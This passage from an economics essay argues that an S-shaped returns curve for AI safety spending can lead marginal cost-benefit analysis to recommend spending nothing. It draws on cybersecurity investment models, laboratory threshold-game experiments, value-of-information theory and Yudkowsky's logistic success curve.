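In net terms, less is at stake in that disagreement than it may seem. At G = 5.5, wrongly funding the program costs 0.15 percent of GDP a year, and at G = 6, wrongly refusing it costs 0.30 percent. Near the jump, the two budgets are by construction almost equally good. They still burden society differently, because the program takes about 5 percent of society's income and cuts the hazard to a tenth of what it would otherwise be. A planner who puts any extra weight on survival, beyond what G already includes, therefore has a reason to fund the program.

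### Budgets with a ceiling

A legislature, board or treaty may cap spending below the best budget. On a convex curve the cap does limited harm, because the planner can still spend up to it, and the dollars below the cap are the most productive ones. On the logistic curve the cap can make it best to spend nothing.

With G = 10, net benefit is negative for any positive spending below 3.74 percent of GDP, so if the spending cap is below that level, the best budget is zero. If the cap is between 3.74 and 5.44 percent, the planner should spend all of it. If the cap is higher, the best budget stays at 5.44 percent.

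At a cap of exactly 3.74, the planner is indifferent between spending the full amount and spending nothing, yet one more unit of spending would return about 4.7 times its cost. The average return is only 1 because the early spending achieves so little. The planner would gain far more from raising the cap than from rearranging spending under it.

The table of average costs also shows how large the stake must be for a capped program to pass the total test. The stake must be about 8 percent of GDP a year if spending is capped at 4 percent of GDP, about 25 percent if the cap is 3 percent, and 468 percent if the cap is 1 percent. By this test, a government that will spend no more than 1 percent of GDP on a problem with this curve should usually spend nothing on it.

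A cap on the budget can also make it wasteful to spread money evenly. Udell and Boyd give an example with several identical projects, each of which succeeds only if it gets one full unit of money. If the funder has less than one unit, no project can succeed. If the funder has nine and a half units for ten projects, none will succeed if the money is split equally, but nine will if they are fully funded.

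### The 37 percent rule in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity economists have already debated this problem. In Gordon and Loeb's model, an attack would breach a firm's data with probability v and cause a loss of ℓ. Spending z lowers that probability to p(z). The expected loss without spending, vℓ, corresponds to the stake.

Gordon and Loeb showed that the best investment is at most 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss for two convex families, v/(αz + 1)^β and v^(αz + 1), where α and β measure how productive the spending is. They left open whether the limit holds for every curve with diminishing returns.

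Lelarge's *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) shows that a log-convex breach function, meaning one whose logarithm is convex, guarantees it. With such a function, each further dollar removes at most the same proportion of the remaining risk as the dollar before. An exponential function just meets this condition because each dollar removes the same proportion.

The proof takes a few lines. Let z* be the best investment and p* the breach probability that remains. At z*, the first-order condition makes the slope of log p equal to −1/(ℓp*). A convex curve lies above its tangents, so following the tangent back to zero spending gives

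log v ≥ log p* + z*/(ℓp*)

The ratio of spending to the expected loss that remains is r = z*/(ℓp*). Rearranging gives z* ≤ vℓ × re^(−r). The expression re^(−r) is largest at r = 1, where it equals 1/e, so z* can't exceed vℓ/e.

Lelarge also explains why log-convexity might be reasonable. Suppose a firm can buy protections that work independently. An attack must get past all of them, so their effects multiply, and the firm buys the most cost-effective ones first. If it can buy fractions of a protection, the resulting curve is log-convex. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the Gordon-Loeb model, similarly defends diminishing returns by arguing that rational managers take the best opportunities first. Both arguments require that each measure's value doesn't depend on the others. If one protection is useless without another, the firm can't always start with the spending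 that reduces risk the most, because that spending may only work after an earlier purchase.

The logistic curve fails Lelarge's condition everywhere. The slope of log L is −k(1 − L), so each further unit of spending removes a growing share of the remaining hazard, rising from almost nothing toward k. The second derivative of log L is −k²L(1 − L), which is always negative, so the curve is log-concave even above the midpoint, where each further unit removes less hazard in absolute terms than the one before.

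So the 37 percent limit doesn't apply, and at the jump the best budget is 90 percent of the expected loss. This follows from the total test, because when benefit equals cost, the share of the stake that society spends equals the share of the hazard it removes. On the steeper curve with k = 20, the share at the jump is nearly 99 percent. In the example, the best budget drops below 37 percent of the stake only when the stake exceeds about 15.4.

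At G = 10, using the 1/e rule as a ceiling would limit spending to 37 percent of the expected loss, or 3.68 percent of GDP. Spending starts to pay for itself only at 3.74 percent of GDP, so a planner who kept to the ceiling would do best to spend nothing, and would give up a net gain of 4 percent of GDP a year.

### What happens without log-convexity

Kjell Hausken worked out the logistic case in 2006. Willemson, in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, writes Hausken's breach function as

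v / (1 + γ(e^(φz) − 1))

Setting φ = k, γ = 1/(1 + e^(km)) and v = L(0) turns this into the logistic hazard curve exactly. Hausken found that investment is zero at low vulnerabilities, jumps to a positive level at intermediate ones and then rises gradually. The same pattern holds in the example when the potential loss is worth 10 percent of GDP a year and v varies. The best budget is zero until v reaches about 57 percent, then jumps to 5.11 percent of GDP and climbs to 5.44 percent as v approaches 100 percent.

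Hausken also presented a class of curves with diminishing returns that breaks the 37 percent limit, but his examples dropped some of Gordon and Loeb's other conditions, such as continuous first and second derivatives. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, found a counterexample that stays closer to the original model:

p(z) = v(1 − z/b)^c for z below b, and zero from there on

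Here b is the price of complete security. The curve is convex for any c above 1, but its logarithm is concave. Depending on b, the best investment can be as high as ((c − 1)/c)^(c − 1) of the expected loss. This share is close to 1/e when c is very large and rises to one half as c falls to 2. For example, if c = 2 and complete security costs as much as the expected loss, the firm should spend half that amount, which removes three-quarters of the risk.

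Gordon and Loeb required the second derivative to be continuous, which keeps c above 2. Willemson sees no economic reason for that requirement. Without it, c can fall toward 1, and the share approaches 100 percent. His curves also break the assumption that money can never remove the risk completely, but he shows that replacing the end of the curve with a thin tail fixes this without changing the optimum. *Investing in Cybersecurity* accepts that the rule can fail in Hausken's and Willemson's cases.

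In Willemson's examples, a firm may spend almost the whole expected loss, but its budget grows smoothly from zero as the expected loss rises, because his curve is convex and the marginal test works. High spending relative to the stake therefore doesn't prove that the budget jumps at a threshold. The logistic curve produces both, but the jump comes from its stretch of increasing returns.

An opponent who reacts to the defense can create a stretch of increasing returns even when the technology has none. In *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, Ebel and Mitra (2023) keep a log-convex breach function but let the attacker choose how many attempts to make after seeing the defense. The defender's problem is then no longer convex, and the defender's best investment changes abruptly at certain levels of initial vulnerability.

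In one of Ebel and Mitra's illustrations, each attempt costs the attacker 1 and succeeds 75 percent of the time against an unimproved system. A breach gains the attacker 10 and costs the defender 10. If the defender invests 6.88, the success rate falls to about 10 percent and the attacker gives up. The defender's total cost keeps falling up to that point, so full deterrence is best. A defender who assumed a single attack, regardless of the defense, would invest only 1.74. Ebel and Mitra find that the original model generally recommends too little because it makes this assumption.

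### Paying to remove the whole risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate what fraction of consumption people would give up every year, forever, to eliminate the risk of extinction from advanced AI. With logarithmic utility, a discount rate of 3 percent and growth of 30 percent a year, people would give up 87.5 percent to eliminate a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. To eliminate a 1 percent risk of immediate extinction and a further 1 percent risk fifty years later, people would give up more than 10 percent at every growth and discount rate Growiec and Prettner try.

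This calculation treats complete safety as an all-or-nothing purchase and gives the highest price worth paying for it. In the terms of the example, it estimates the stake but leaves out the hazard curve.

The 87.5 percent comes out of consumption that grows by 30 percent a year, so people who paid it would be back at today's standard of living in about seven years. The figure also depends on how far today's consumption exceeds the level at which life has no value. With logarithmic utility, the fraction is 1 − e^(−q(ln C + g/ρ)), where q is the probability of immediate extinction, C is today's consumption as a multiple of that level, g is growth and ρ is the discount rate. The published results imply a C of about 47,000. If C were 50, the fraction would still be 75 percent.

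Growiec and Prettner compare these figures with actual spending, which they put close to zero percent of GDP, and conclude that society is underinvesting colossally. That conclusion holds only if some budget below the maximum price would remove much of the risk. Their calculation has no curve linking spending to risk, so it can't show whether such a budget exists or how large it is.

By their conversion for the United States, 87.5 percent of consumption is about 61 percent of GDP. If that is the yearly stake, the best budget on the example's logistic curve is only 6.4 percent of GDP, one percentage point more than at a stake of 10 percent. If the threshold were at 70 percent of GDP instead of 4 percent, the best budget at the same stake would be zero.

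## How marginal analysis recommends zero just below a threshold

Governments usually set a budget by starting from last year's figure and asking whether a little more or a little less would be better. In the example, with a stake of 10 percent of GDP a year, a government that does this ends up spending zero if it starts below the local minimum at 2.56 percent of GDP, even though a budget of 5.44 percent would yield a net gain of 4.03.

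The next dollar buys 0.7 cents' worth of safety at zero spending, 5 cents' worth at 1 percent of GDP, 35 cents' worth at 2 percent and 90 cents' worth at 2.5 percent. At every budget above zero in this range, an analyst can truthfully report that the next dollar loses money and that a slightly smaller budget would be better. Acting on each report in turn would cut the budget to zero.

A government that cuts safety spending from 2 percent of GDP to zero gains 1.82 percent of GDP a year. It would gain 5.85 percent by raising spending to 5.44 percent of GDP instead, but an analyst who compares only neighboring budgets would miss that option. The mistake is to infer that because the next dollar isn't worth spending, no larger increase is either. This inference is valid under diminishing returns, which is why Jones's zero-spending rule can depend on the first dollar alone.

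The marginal return doesn't show which side of the threshold a program is on. The next dollar returns 35 cents whether spending is at 2 percent of GDP or 6 percent, but the program at 6 percent should shrink slightly and the one at 2 percent should nearly triple.

With a sharper threshold, a program can be very close to success while its marginal return is still near zero. If k is 20 instead of 2, the next dollar returns 0.9 cents at a budget of 3.5 percent of GDP. Yet spending another 0.76 percent of GDP would remove more than 99 percent of the hazard, a benefit worth almost 10 percent of GDP a year.

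### An elasticity measured at the wrong budget

Before solving his model, Jones makes a quick estimate of the best budget that has the same weakness. He uses the elasticity of the hazard, η, which is the percentage by which the hazard falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Multiplying both sides of the first-order condition by x/δ(x) and rearranging gives

s/(1 − s) = η × δ(x) × value of life

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, and the value of life is a multiple of yearly consumption. Jones uses an elasticity of 0.01, a risk of 1 percent and a value of life of 180, and concludes that society should probably spend at least 1.8 percent of GDP. (The estimate mixes units in the same way as his main calibration, and correcting this gives 0.18 percent.) He notes that the calculation ignores how the elasticity changes with spending.

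On his exponential curve with baseline values, the elasticity is 0.01 at a budget of about 0.3 percent of GDP and about 0.27 at the 15.8 percent he recommends. On the logistic curve, the elasticity is kx(1 − L), which rises by a factor of about two thousand, from 0.005 at 1 percent of GDP to 10.3 at 5.44 percent.

With the example's constant cost per unit of spending, the formula becomes

x = η × L(x) × G

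An analyst who measures the elasticity at a budget of 1 percent of GDP calculates a best budget of 0.05 percent of GDP (0.005 × 0.998 × 10) and would cut the program by 95 percent. With inputs measured at a budget of 5.44 percent, the same formula gives 5.44 percent. The formula is therefore right if the analyst measures at the best budget, which is what the analyst is trying to find.

The right side of the formula equals the current budget times the return on the next dollar, so it contains no more information than the marginal test. Using it repeatedly can be worse than using it once. At 3 percent of GDP, where the next dollar returns $2.10, the formula gives a budget of 6.30 percent. Measuring again at 6.30 percent gives 1.24 percent, and measuring again there gives 0.10 percent. A planner who reset the budget this way every year would overshoot the best budget, then undershoot it, and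 then abandon the program.

### Pilots and gradual expansion

Officials often test an expensive idea with a small program and expand the program if the results are good. Suppose a government raises safety spending by half a percent of GDP at a time and evaluates each increase separately.

| Expansion (% of GDP a year) | Share of hazard removed | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.06% | $0.01 |
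| 0.5 to 1 | 0.16% | $0.03 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 0.42% | $0.08 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1.1% | $0.23 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 2.9% | $0.59 |
| 2.5 to 3 | 7.2% | $1.44 |
| 3 to 3.5 | 15.0% | $2.99 |
| 3.5 to 4 | 23.1% | $4.62 |

Five expansions in a row fail a marginal cost-benefit test. After the fifth, the program costs 2.5 percent of GDP, or about $720 billion a year in the United States, and has removed less than 5 percent of the hazard. A legislature would be very unlikely to approve a sixth.

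In practice the evaluators would have even less evidence. At Jones's baseline risk, a pilot that cost 1 percent of GDP a year would lower the chance of extinction from 1 percent to about 0.999 percent, a difference no study could detect.

In the table, each of the second to fifth expansions removes 2.6 to 2.7 times as much hazard as the one before. Evaluators who tracked the trend in returns as well as their level would see that the program was becoming more effective. They still couldn't tell where the growth would end, because the early part of a logistic curve is almost exactly exponential, and a small hazard with a nearby threshold looks almost the same there as a large hazard with a distant one. If the stake were 1 percent of GDP instead of 10 and the midpoint were 2.85 percent instead of 4, the marginal returns would differ by less than 5 percent at every budget up to 1 percent of GDP,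 but the best budget would be zero instead of 5.44 percent.

Small yearly adjustments can also shrink a budget to zero if it starts slightly too low. Suppose officials change the budget each year by half the net return on the next dollar, so that a return of 90 cents leads to a cut of 0.05 percent of GDP. A budget that starts at 2.5 percent of GDP is still at 2.2 percent after three years, but the cuts get larger as returns fall, and it reaches zero in the ninth year. A budget that starts at 2.6 percent rises past the threshold and settles at 5.44 percent after about a decade.

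Schulman (1975), in *Nonincremental Policy Making*, objects to the view that policy is made through marginal adjustments that hand out benefits piece by piece. He argues that some policies are indivisible, and his main example is crewed space exploration. A program that gets astronauts halfway to the Moon has not produced half the benefit. Whether AI safety spending resembles such a program is an empirical question about the shape of its returns curve.

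### When two funders share the cost

So far one planner has paid for everything. But reducing the risk of extinction benefits every country, so each can hope that the others will pay. Suppose two funders each value removing the reducible hazard at G = 5, so together they value it at 10, as before. All amounts are percentages of their combined GDP.

If one funder gives nothing, the other must pay for the whole program. No budget passes the total test unless the stake exceeds 5.67, so a funder with a stake of 5 does best to give nothing too. Both giving nothing is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing only its own contribution.

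There is also an equilibrium in which each funder gives 2.52 percent of GDP, for a total of 5.03. Each then has a net benefit of 1.92 percent of GDP a year. If one withdrew, total spending would fall to 2.52 percent, the program would remove only about 5 percent of the hazard, and the withdrawing funder's net benefit would drop to 0.24. The total is below the planner's 5.44 because each funder counts only its own half of the benefit from the last dollar. This free-riding costs the two of them together 0.19 percent of GDP a year, compared with 4.03 if they get stuck at zero.

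Many unequal splits of the 5.03 are equilibria too. A funder will pay up to about 4.43 if its contribution completes the program, so the other may need to give only just over 0.6. With such a wide range of possible splits, the funders may disagree over shares, and a dispute can lead both to give nothing.

Adding funders makes agreement harder to sustain on a gentle curve. Four funders who each value removal at 2.5 still have an equilibrium with total spending of 4.48. With five who each value it at 2, the last dollar never returns more than a dollar to whoever gives it, even at the midpoint, and the only equilibrium is zero. An equilibrium with positive spending requires fewer than Gk/4 equal funders. A steeper curve raises this limit, and with a perfect step any number of funders could each cover an equal share.

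### Experiments with known and unknown thresholds

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this kind of game in the laboratory in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg and divided them into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip that anyone contributed paid each member €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15.

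The students also had €20 that they couldn't spend on chips, so that nobody could lose their own money. Including that sum, each student would take home €32.50 if everyone in the group contributed 15 chips, and €16 if nobody contributed. Both outcomes are equilibria, because a student acting alone can supply at most 20 of the 150 chips. Before contributing, the students made non-binding proposals for a group target and non-binding pledges of individual amounts.

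Eight of ten groups reached the threshold when they knew what it was, and in each of the two failures one member gave much less than they had pledged. When only the loss was uncertain, anywhere between €10 and €20, all ten groups succeeded. When only the threshold was uncertain, anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, groups contributed 77 chips on average, and nine of the ten didn't reach 100. The tenth did, but it still had a 93 percent chance of failure, and it failed. When both the loss and the threshold were uncertain, three groups got past 100 chips, but they also failed.

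The students who were uncertain about the threshold proposed an average target of 166 chips, compared with 152 in the groups that knew it. Their average pledge was 15.8 chips, but 82 percent of them gave less than they had pledged.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) then varied the width of the range around 150 chips, with ten groups for each width.

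| Possible thresholds (chips) | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145-to-155 version, the six groups that were not certain to avoid the loss had at least a 30 percent chance of doing so. When the range was ten chips wider, every group failed. The results for the known threshold and for the widest range match the 2012 results, including the one group with a 93 percent chance of failure. The two sets of results may come from the same sessions, so they shouldn't count as a replication.

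The theory had predicted that cooperation would start to fail when the range of possible thresholds was between 10 and 20 chips wide. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the range, each chip within it lowers the chance of the loss by one divided by the width. A chip costs €1 and always pays €0.05. With a loss of €15 and a width of 10, the lower chance of loss is worth another €1.50 to the buyer, who comes out ahead. With a width of 20, the chip is worth only €0.80 in total, and the buyer loses money. The buyer breaks even at a width of about 15.8 chips. As with the five funders on the logistic curve, cooperation fails when the last unit of spending is worth less to its buyer than it costs.

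Others have found similar results. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group succeeded when the threshold was known, and uncertainty did the most damage when players didn't know how likely each possible threshold was. Groups handled uncertainty better when members signaled early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reviews this literature, adds that people still cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold.

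These games were easier than the real problem because the players were equals, they knew the payoffs, and success cost little relative to the loss. Governments funding AI safety would differ widely in income and stakes, and they wouldn't know where the threshold was or whether there was one.

### Seed money, and a different kind of zero

If funders are stuck at zero because no one wants to go first, a large opening gift can help. In the two-funder example, if one funder publicly commits just over 0.6 percent of GDP, the other's best response is to contribute about 4.43 percent. The second funder would barely gain from this, so a real one might refuse, but a larger opening gift would increase its gain.

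The economist James Andreoni made this argument about charities in 1998. When a project has large fixed costs, donors may all give nothing even though they would all like to see it built, and announcing a seed gift can prevent this. *Seeds to Succeed*, a laboratory test of his theory, supported it for projects with sufficiently high fixed costs. For *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, researchers wrote to 3,000 households on behalf of a university and varied how much of the campaign's goal the university had already raised. Increasing the seed money from 10 to 67 percent of the goal increased contributions nearly sixfold. Promising refunds if the campaign fell short also increased giving. Part of the seed-money effect could come from donors taking a large early gift as evidence that the project is good.

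Free-riding can also produce zero contributions under diminishing returns, for a different reason. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms. The provider and the firms can all pay for additional safety training, and accidents become less costly along a convex curve as the total amount of training grows. Each firm wants a certain total, k_m, and tops up what the provider has done. If the provider's training is worth n^ρ to the firm, the firm invests

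max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

In Tsoy's model, a firm invests nothing if the provider has already done enough. Each unit of useful training from the provider replaces a unit from the firm until the firm's contribution reaches zero, so the total never falls, though the provider may still invest less than would be best for the industry. A funder below a threshold instead gives nothing because others have done too little, and a first contribution can bring in a much larger one. Tsoy limits the model to everyday errors, such as unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophic risks.

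Someone who sees only that a government or company spends nothing can't tell which of these cases applies. Chevalier notes that Jones doesn't specify who would pay for AI safety, and that very few countries pay for asteroid defense. The United States spends about twice as much per person on it as Europe, and other countries spend almost nothing. They may be relying on work the United States has done, or they may see no point in a small contribution. She also warns that if one country slows its AI development for safety, others may take more risks, which would make the problem harder than either model assumes.

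### Why small donors can think at the margin

The marginal test is right for a donor who can't affect what others give. A gift of $1 million is a few millionths of a percent of US GDP. Any smooth curve is practically a straight line over so short a distance, so the average return on the gift equals the marginal return. If total spending is 1 percent of GDP, the donor buys 5 cents' worth of safety per dollar, regardless of how productive spending would be at 4 percent.

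Almost every private donor is small in this sense. Starting from zero, a donor in the example would have to give 3.74 percent of GDP a year, or about $1.1 trillion in the United States, for the total benefit to cover the cost. Even with total spending already at 2.4 percent of GDP, a gift would have to exceed 0.3 percent, close to $90 billion a year, for its benefit to cover its cost. A government can spend that much, but a foundation usually can't unless its gift leads others to give too.

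A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2025 shows how the two perspectives can get mixed up. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), summarized Jones's paper and put global spending on AI safety in 2024 at just over $100 million. By this account, the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much. A commenter objected that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, roughly 1/2,000 of the $10 million value Jones uses for a life. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was writing for policymakers, who use standard values for American lives, and wasn't ranking causes for donors.

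The reply is right about the audience. The objection also compares a price with a valuation, since $10 million is the most a government would pay to save a life, not the cost of saving one through AI safety spending. In the example, if the stake is American lives valued at $10 million each, saving one through safety spending costs about $200 million at the margin when the budget is 1 percent of GDP, and $2 million at the midpoint, where marginal returns peak. A government that would pay $10 million gets a good deal at the midpoint. A donor who can save a life for $5,000 elsewhere should still give there, at any point on the curve, unless counting lives abroad or in future generations changes the comparison. Counting everyone alive today would divide the $2 million by about 24, to roughly $85,000.

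Another commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* asked how much risk reduction a dollar buys. The commenter worried that a sudden $100 billion a year might do more harm than good, because many people in the field believe that others' efforts have increased the risk. The logistic curve rules out that harm by assumption, since more spending never raises the hazard. Even so, the money would be wasted on the example's curve. $100 billion is about a thousand times what the world spent in 2024, but it is only about 0.35 percent of US GDP and would remove about 0.03 percent of the reducible hazard.

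### Checks that reveal a distant optimum

An analyst can guard against the error by evaluating large spending increases as well as small ones. The table shows the return on several expansions of a program that now costs 1 percent of GDP a year.

| New budget (% of GDP a year) | Added cost | Added benefit | Return per added dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.04 | $0.08 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.16 | $0.16 |
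| 3 | 2 | 1.17 | $0.58 |
| 4 | 3 | 4.98 | $1.66 |
| 5.44 | 4.44 | 9.45 | $2.13 |

Doubling or tripling the program would not be worth the cost, but quadrupling it would. Most officials would already consider a doubling bold, yet an analyst who looked no further would still recommend cuts. The analysis should therefore cover budgets up to the largest that society could afford and the stake could justify. In the example, the range can stop at 10 percent of GDP, because a budget larger than the stake cannot be worth its cost.

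If a computer searches from several starting budgets, at least one should lie beyond any plausible threshold. Otherwise every search may end at zero, and their agreement would not show that zero is best. Officials can do something similar without a model by asking one team to plan the best program for 1 percent of GDP and another to plan the best one for 6 percent. The second team may propose projects that no one would reach by adding to the small program, such as facilities that are useless until complete.

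Analysts should also report the benefit at every budget they considered, not just the recommended one. Readers can then see whether returns are already falling at the current budget or still rising, which is a reason to consider larger budgets. An analyst who can report only a marginal return or an elasticity should state the budget at which it applies. An elasticity of 0.005 at 1 percent of GDP is compatible with a best budget of either zero or 5.44 percent.

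## Reasons to expect or doubt an S-shaped curve

The logistic curve in the example is an assumption. Real returns to safety spending would follow something like it if the first money went on set-up costs, if safeguards worked only in combination, or if early research was too weak to change anyone's decisions. Other features of safety work suggest diminishing returns. Nobody has measured how the probability of catastrophe changes with spending.

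### Fixed costs

Suppose the first F percent of GDP a year pays for buildings, computers and trained staff that remove no hazard by themselves, and that returns diminish after that:

L(x) = 1 for x up to F, and e^(−(x − F)) for x above F

With a fixed cost F of 2 percent of GDP and a stake G of 10, marginal benefit is zero until spending covers the fixed cost, then jumps to 10 and declines as spending rises. It equals marginal cost when spending is 4.30 percent of GDP, where net benefit is 4.70. Spending nothing is again a local optimum. As the stake grows, the best budget stays at zero until the stake reaches 4.51, then jumps to 3.51 percent of GDP. Without the fixed cost, the best budget would rise smoothly from zero once the stake passed 1.

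Any fixed cost makes the best budget jump, but a small fixed cost hardly matters. If F were $100 million a year, the best budget would jump from zero to about $8 billion at a stake of 1.03. At G = 10, it would be about $660 billion. Fixed costs make marginal analysis badly misleading only if they are a sizable part of total spending.

### Safeguards that work only together

An AI company may need to keep thieves away from its model, notice when the model deceives its testers, and stop it from acting outside its permissions. If a single gap is enough to cause a catastrophe, every safeguard has to hold. If n safeguards each hold independently with probability p, they all hold with probability p^n.

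If ten independent safeguards each work with probability p = 0.5, the chance that all ten work is 0.1 percent, and raising every p by one percentage point adds only 0.02 points. At p = 0.9 the chance is 35 percent, and the same increase adds about 4 points.

The overall curve can be S-shaped even if spending on each safeguard has diminishing returns. Suppose the planner splits a budget of x evenly among the ten, and each then fails with probability 10^(−x/4), so that every extra 4 percent of GDP makes failure ten times less likely. The fraction of hazard removed is

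(1 − 10^(−x/4))^10

| Spending x (% of GDP a year) | Each safeguard holds | All ten hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 68% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 90% | 35% |
| 6 | 97% | 73% |
| 8 | 99% | 90% |

Marginal returns increase until each safeguard's chance of failure has fallen to 1/n, here at 4 percent of GDP. At a stake of 10, the first-order condition holds at 2.34 percent of GDP, where the net benefit is −1.85, and at 6.71 percent, where it is +1.38. The logistic example has the same pattern, which here comes entirely from multiplying ten curves that each have diminishing returns.

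The result reverses if any one safeguard is enough to prevent the catastrophe. The safeguards' failure probabilities are then multiplied together, as in Lelarge's argument about independent protections. If ten safeguards each fail half the time, all ten fail 0.1 percent of the time, and the first one alone removes half the hazard. Real systems mix the two arrangements. A company can put several monitors on the same model, but none helps if thieves run a stolen copy elsewhere.

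The S-shape also depends on the safeguards holding or failing independently. If one shared weakness decides whether all ten hold or fail, the chance that all ten hold is p instead of p^10, and the S-shape disappears.

### Information too weak to change a decision

Much safety spending buys information, such as tests that show whether a system is dangerous. Suppose a regulator thinks a new system has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous and will block it only if that chance exceeds 25 percent. If a test is 70 percent accurate, whether or not the system is dangerous, a warning raises the regulator's estimate to only 21 percent, and the regulator approves the system anyway. The test is worthless until its accuracy passes 75 percent, because below that its result can't change the decision.

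The cut-off of 25 percent makes sense if approving a dangerous system is three times as bad as blocking a safe one. If blocking a safe system counts as a loss of 1, the test is worth 1.2a − 0.9 once a exceeds 75 percent. Halving the error rate from 50 to 25 percent gains nothing, halving it again gains 0.15, and the next halving gains 0.075. So if each halving costs the same, the money spent on the first one acts as a fixed cost.

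The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved a more general result in 1984: under certain conditions, the marginal value of information starts at zero even when decisions adjust smoothly. Suppose, for example, that the right level of precaution is either 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the loss is the square of the gap between the level chosen and the right one. A signal is correct with probability ½ + θ. The best response is to choose ½ + θ if the signal points to 1 and ½ − θ if it points to 0, which lowers the expected loss by θ². Near θ = 0 this gain is negligible, because weak information justifies only a small change of plan, and a small change from an optimal plan gains very little.

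Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, extend the theorem beyond the finite cases Radner and Stiglitz covered. They show that it requires the best decision to change continuously as information increases from zero, and to be the same for every signal when there is no information. It also requires the probabilities of the signals to change smoothly enough where information is zero.

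Their counterexamples show that these conditions can easily fail. A decision-maker who starts out exactly undecided gains from even a slight hint. A test with a tiny chance of revealing the truth for certain is also useful from the start, because that rare result changes the decision. A search for flaws in an AI system could work like this if it usually finds nothing but occasionally finds something decisive.

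The result also depends on how quickly accuracy improves with spending. The strength of evidence typically grows with the square root of the number of independent observations. If θ grows with the square root of spending, θ² grows in proportion to spending, and the first dollar is as useful as the next. Chade and Schlee discuss several models of this kind in which information always has diminishing returns, but they also report an example where its value accelerates with sample size. They conclude that their conditions are restrictive, but that a non-convexity is hard to rule out in any fairly general model.

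*A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) gives a condition under which the first information has no marginal value for any decision-maker. The condition depends only on the information, not on the decision-maker's preferences.

An agency can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing its information well. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures the amount of information by how far it is expected to move beliefs. He proves that information has diminishing returns if the decision-maker always gets the most useful information of each amount. If an adversary picks the least useful information instead, a small enough amount is worthless from almost any starting belief.

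His proof relies on mixing. The regulator can give a tenth of the systems a perfect test, instead of giving all of them a poor one, and get a tenth of the full benefit. This works for an agency that approves many systems, but it helps less when everything depends on a single decision, because the agency would have to decide at random whether to run the test at all.

### Yudkowsky's logistic success curve

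Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in the 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* that success at hard safety problems follows a logistic curve. In the dialogue, an investor in a drone start-up hopes that good advice could raise the chance of a secure product from 0 to 10 percent. A security expert replies that progress should be "measured in multiplicative odds, not additive percentage points".

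In her example, the odds against success are 1,000,000 to 1. Advice that makes success five times as likely improves them to 200,000 to 1, which is still about zero percent. She thinks it could well be worth raising a project's chance of success from 15 percent to 30 or 80 percent. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise that project's chance to 47 percent, a gain about 80,000 times as large in percentage points.

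The logistic hazard curve has this property. Dividing the fraction of hazard removed by the fraction that remains gives

(1 − L)/L = e^(k(x − m))

so each unit of spending multiplies the odds by the same factor, e^k. In the example that factor is 7.4 per percent of GDP, and the odds at zero spending are about 3,000 to 1 against.

Starting odds of a million to one against success do not by themselves justify giving up. With k = 2, those odds would put the midpoint at 6.9 percent of GDP, and at a stake of 10 the best budget would be 8.35 percent of GDP, for a net gain of 1.12. Yudkowsky's pessimism also depends on the claim that the available effort can multiply the odds only a few times.

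The dialogue gives several reasons for that claim. Every part an attacker can reach must be robust, and so must everything those parts interact with, a requirement that resembles the p^n example. Developers can't add robustness at the end. They need a leader with a rare talent for seeing how systems fail. Investors who lack that talent can't recognize it, so extra funding tends to go to another unsuitable leader. Building securely also takes at least 50 percent or two years longer, whichever is less, so careless competitors can reach the market first.

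The dialogue never defines a unit of effort, and the shape of the curve depends on it. Suppose each step multiplies the odds of success by five, starting from a million to one against. If a step means one more unit of effort, about nine more units bring the odds to even. If a step means doubling the effort, reaching even odds takes nearly 400 times the original effort. In the second case, equal percentage increases in effort multiply the odds by equal factors, which gives the log-logistic curve from earlier. That curve is S-shaped only if doubling the effort more than doubles the odds.

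If doubling the effort exactly doubles the odds of success, returns diminish from the first dollar. For example, if spending 4 percent of GDP gives even odds and the stake is worth 10 percent of GDP, the first dollar buys $2.50 worth of safety and the best budget is 2.32 percent of GDP. So measuring success in odds doesn't imply that there is a threshold.

Several people disputed the premises of *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* in online discussions. One pointed to Qubes, an operating system whose designers confine most software to isolated compartments, so that security depends mainly on a small trusted core. If each part of a system holds independently with probability 0.9, a system that needs all ten of its parts to hold is safe 35 percent of the time, while one that needs only two is safe 81 percent of the time. The same commenter also noted that PayPal became good at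 fighting fraud although its founders had not expected the problem, and called odds of a million to one overconfident.

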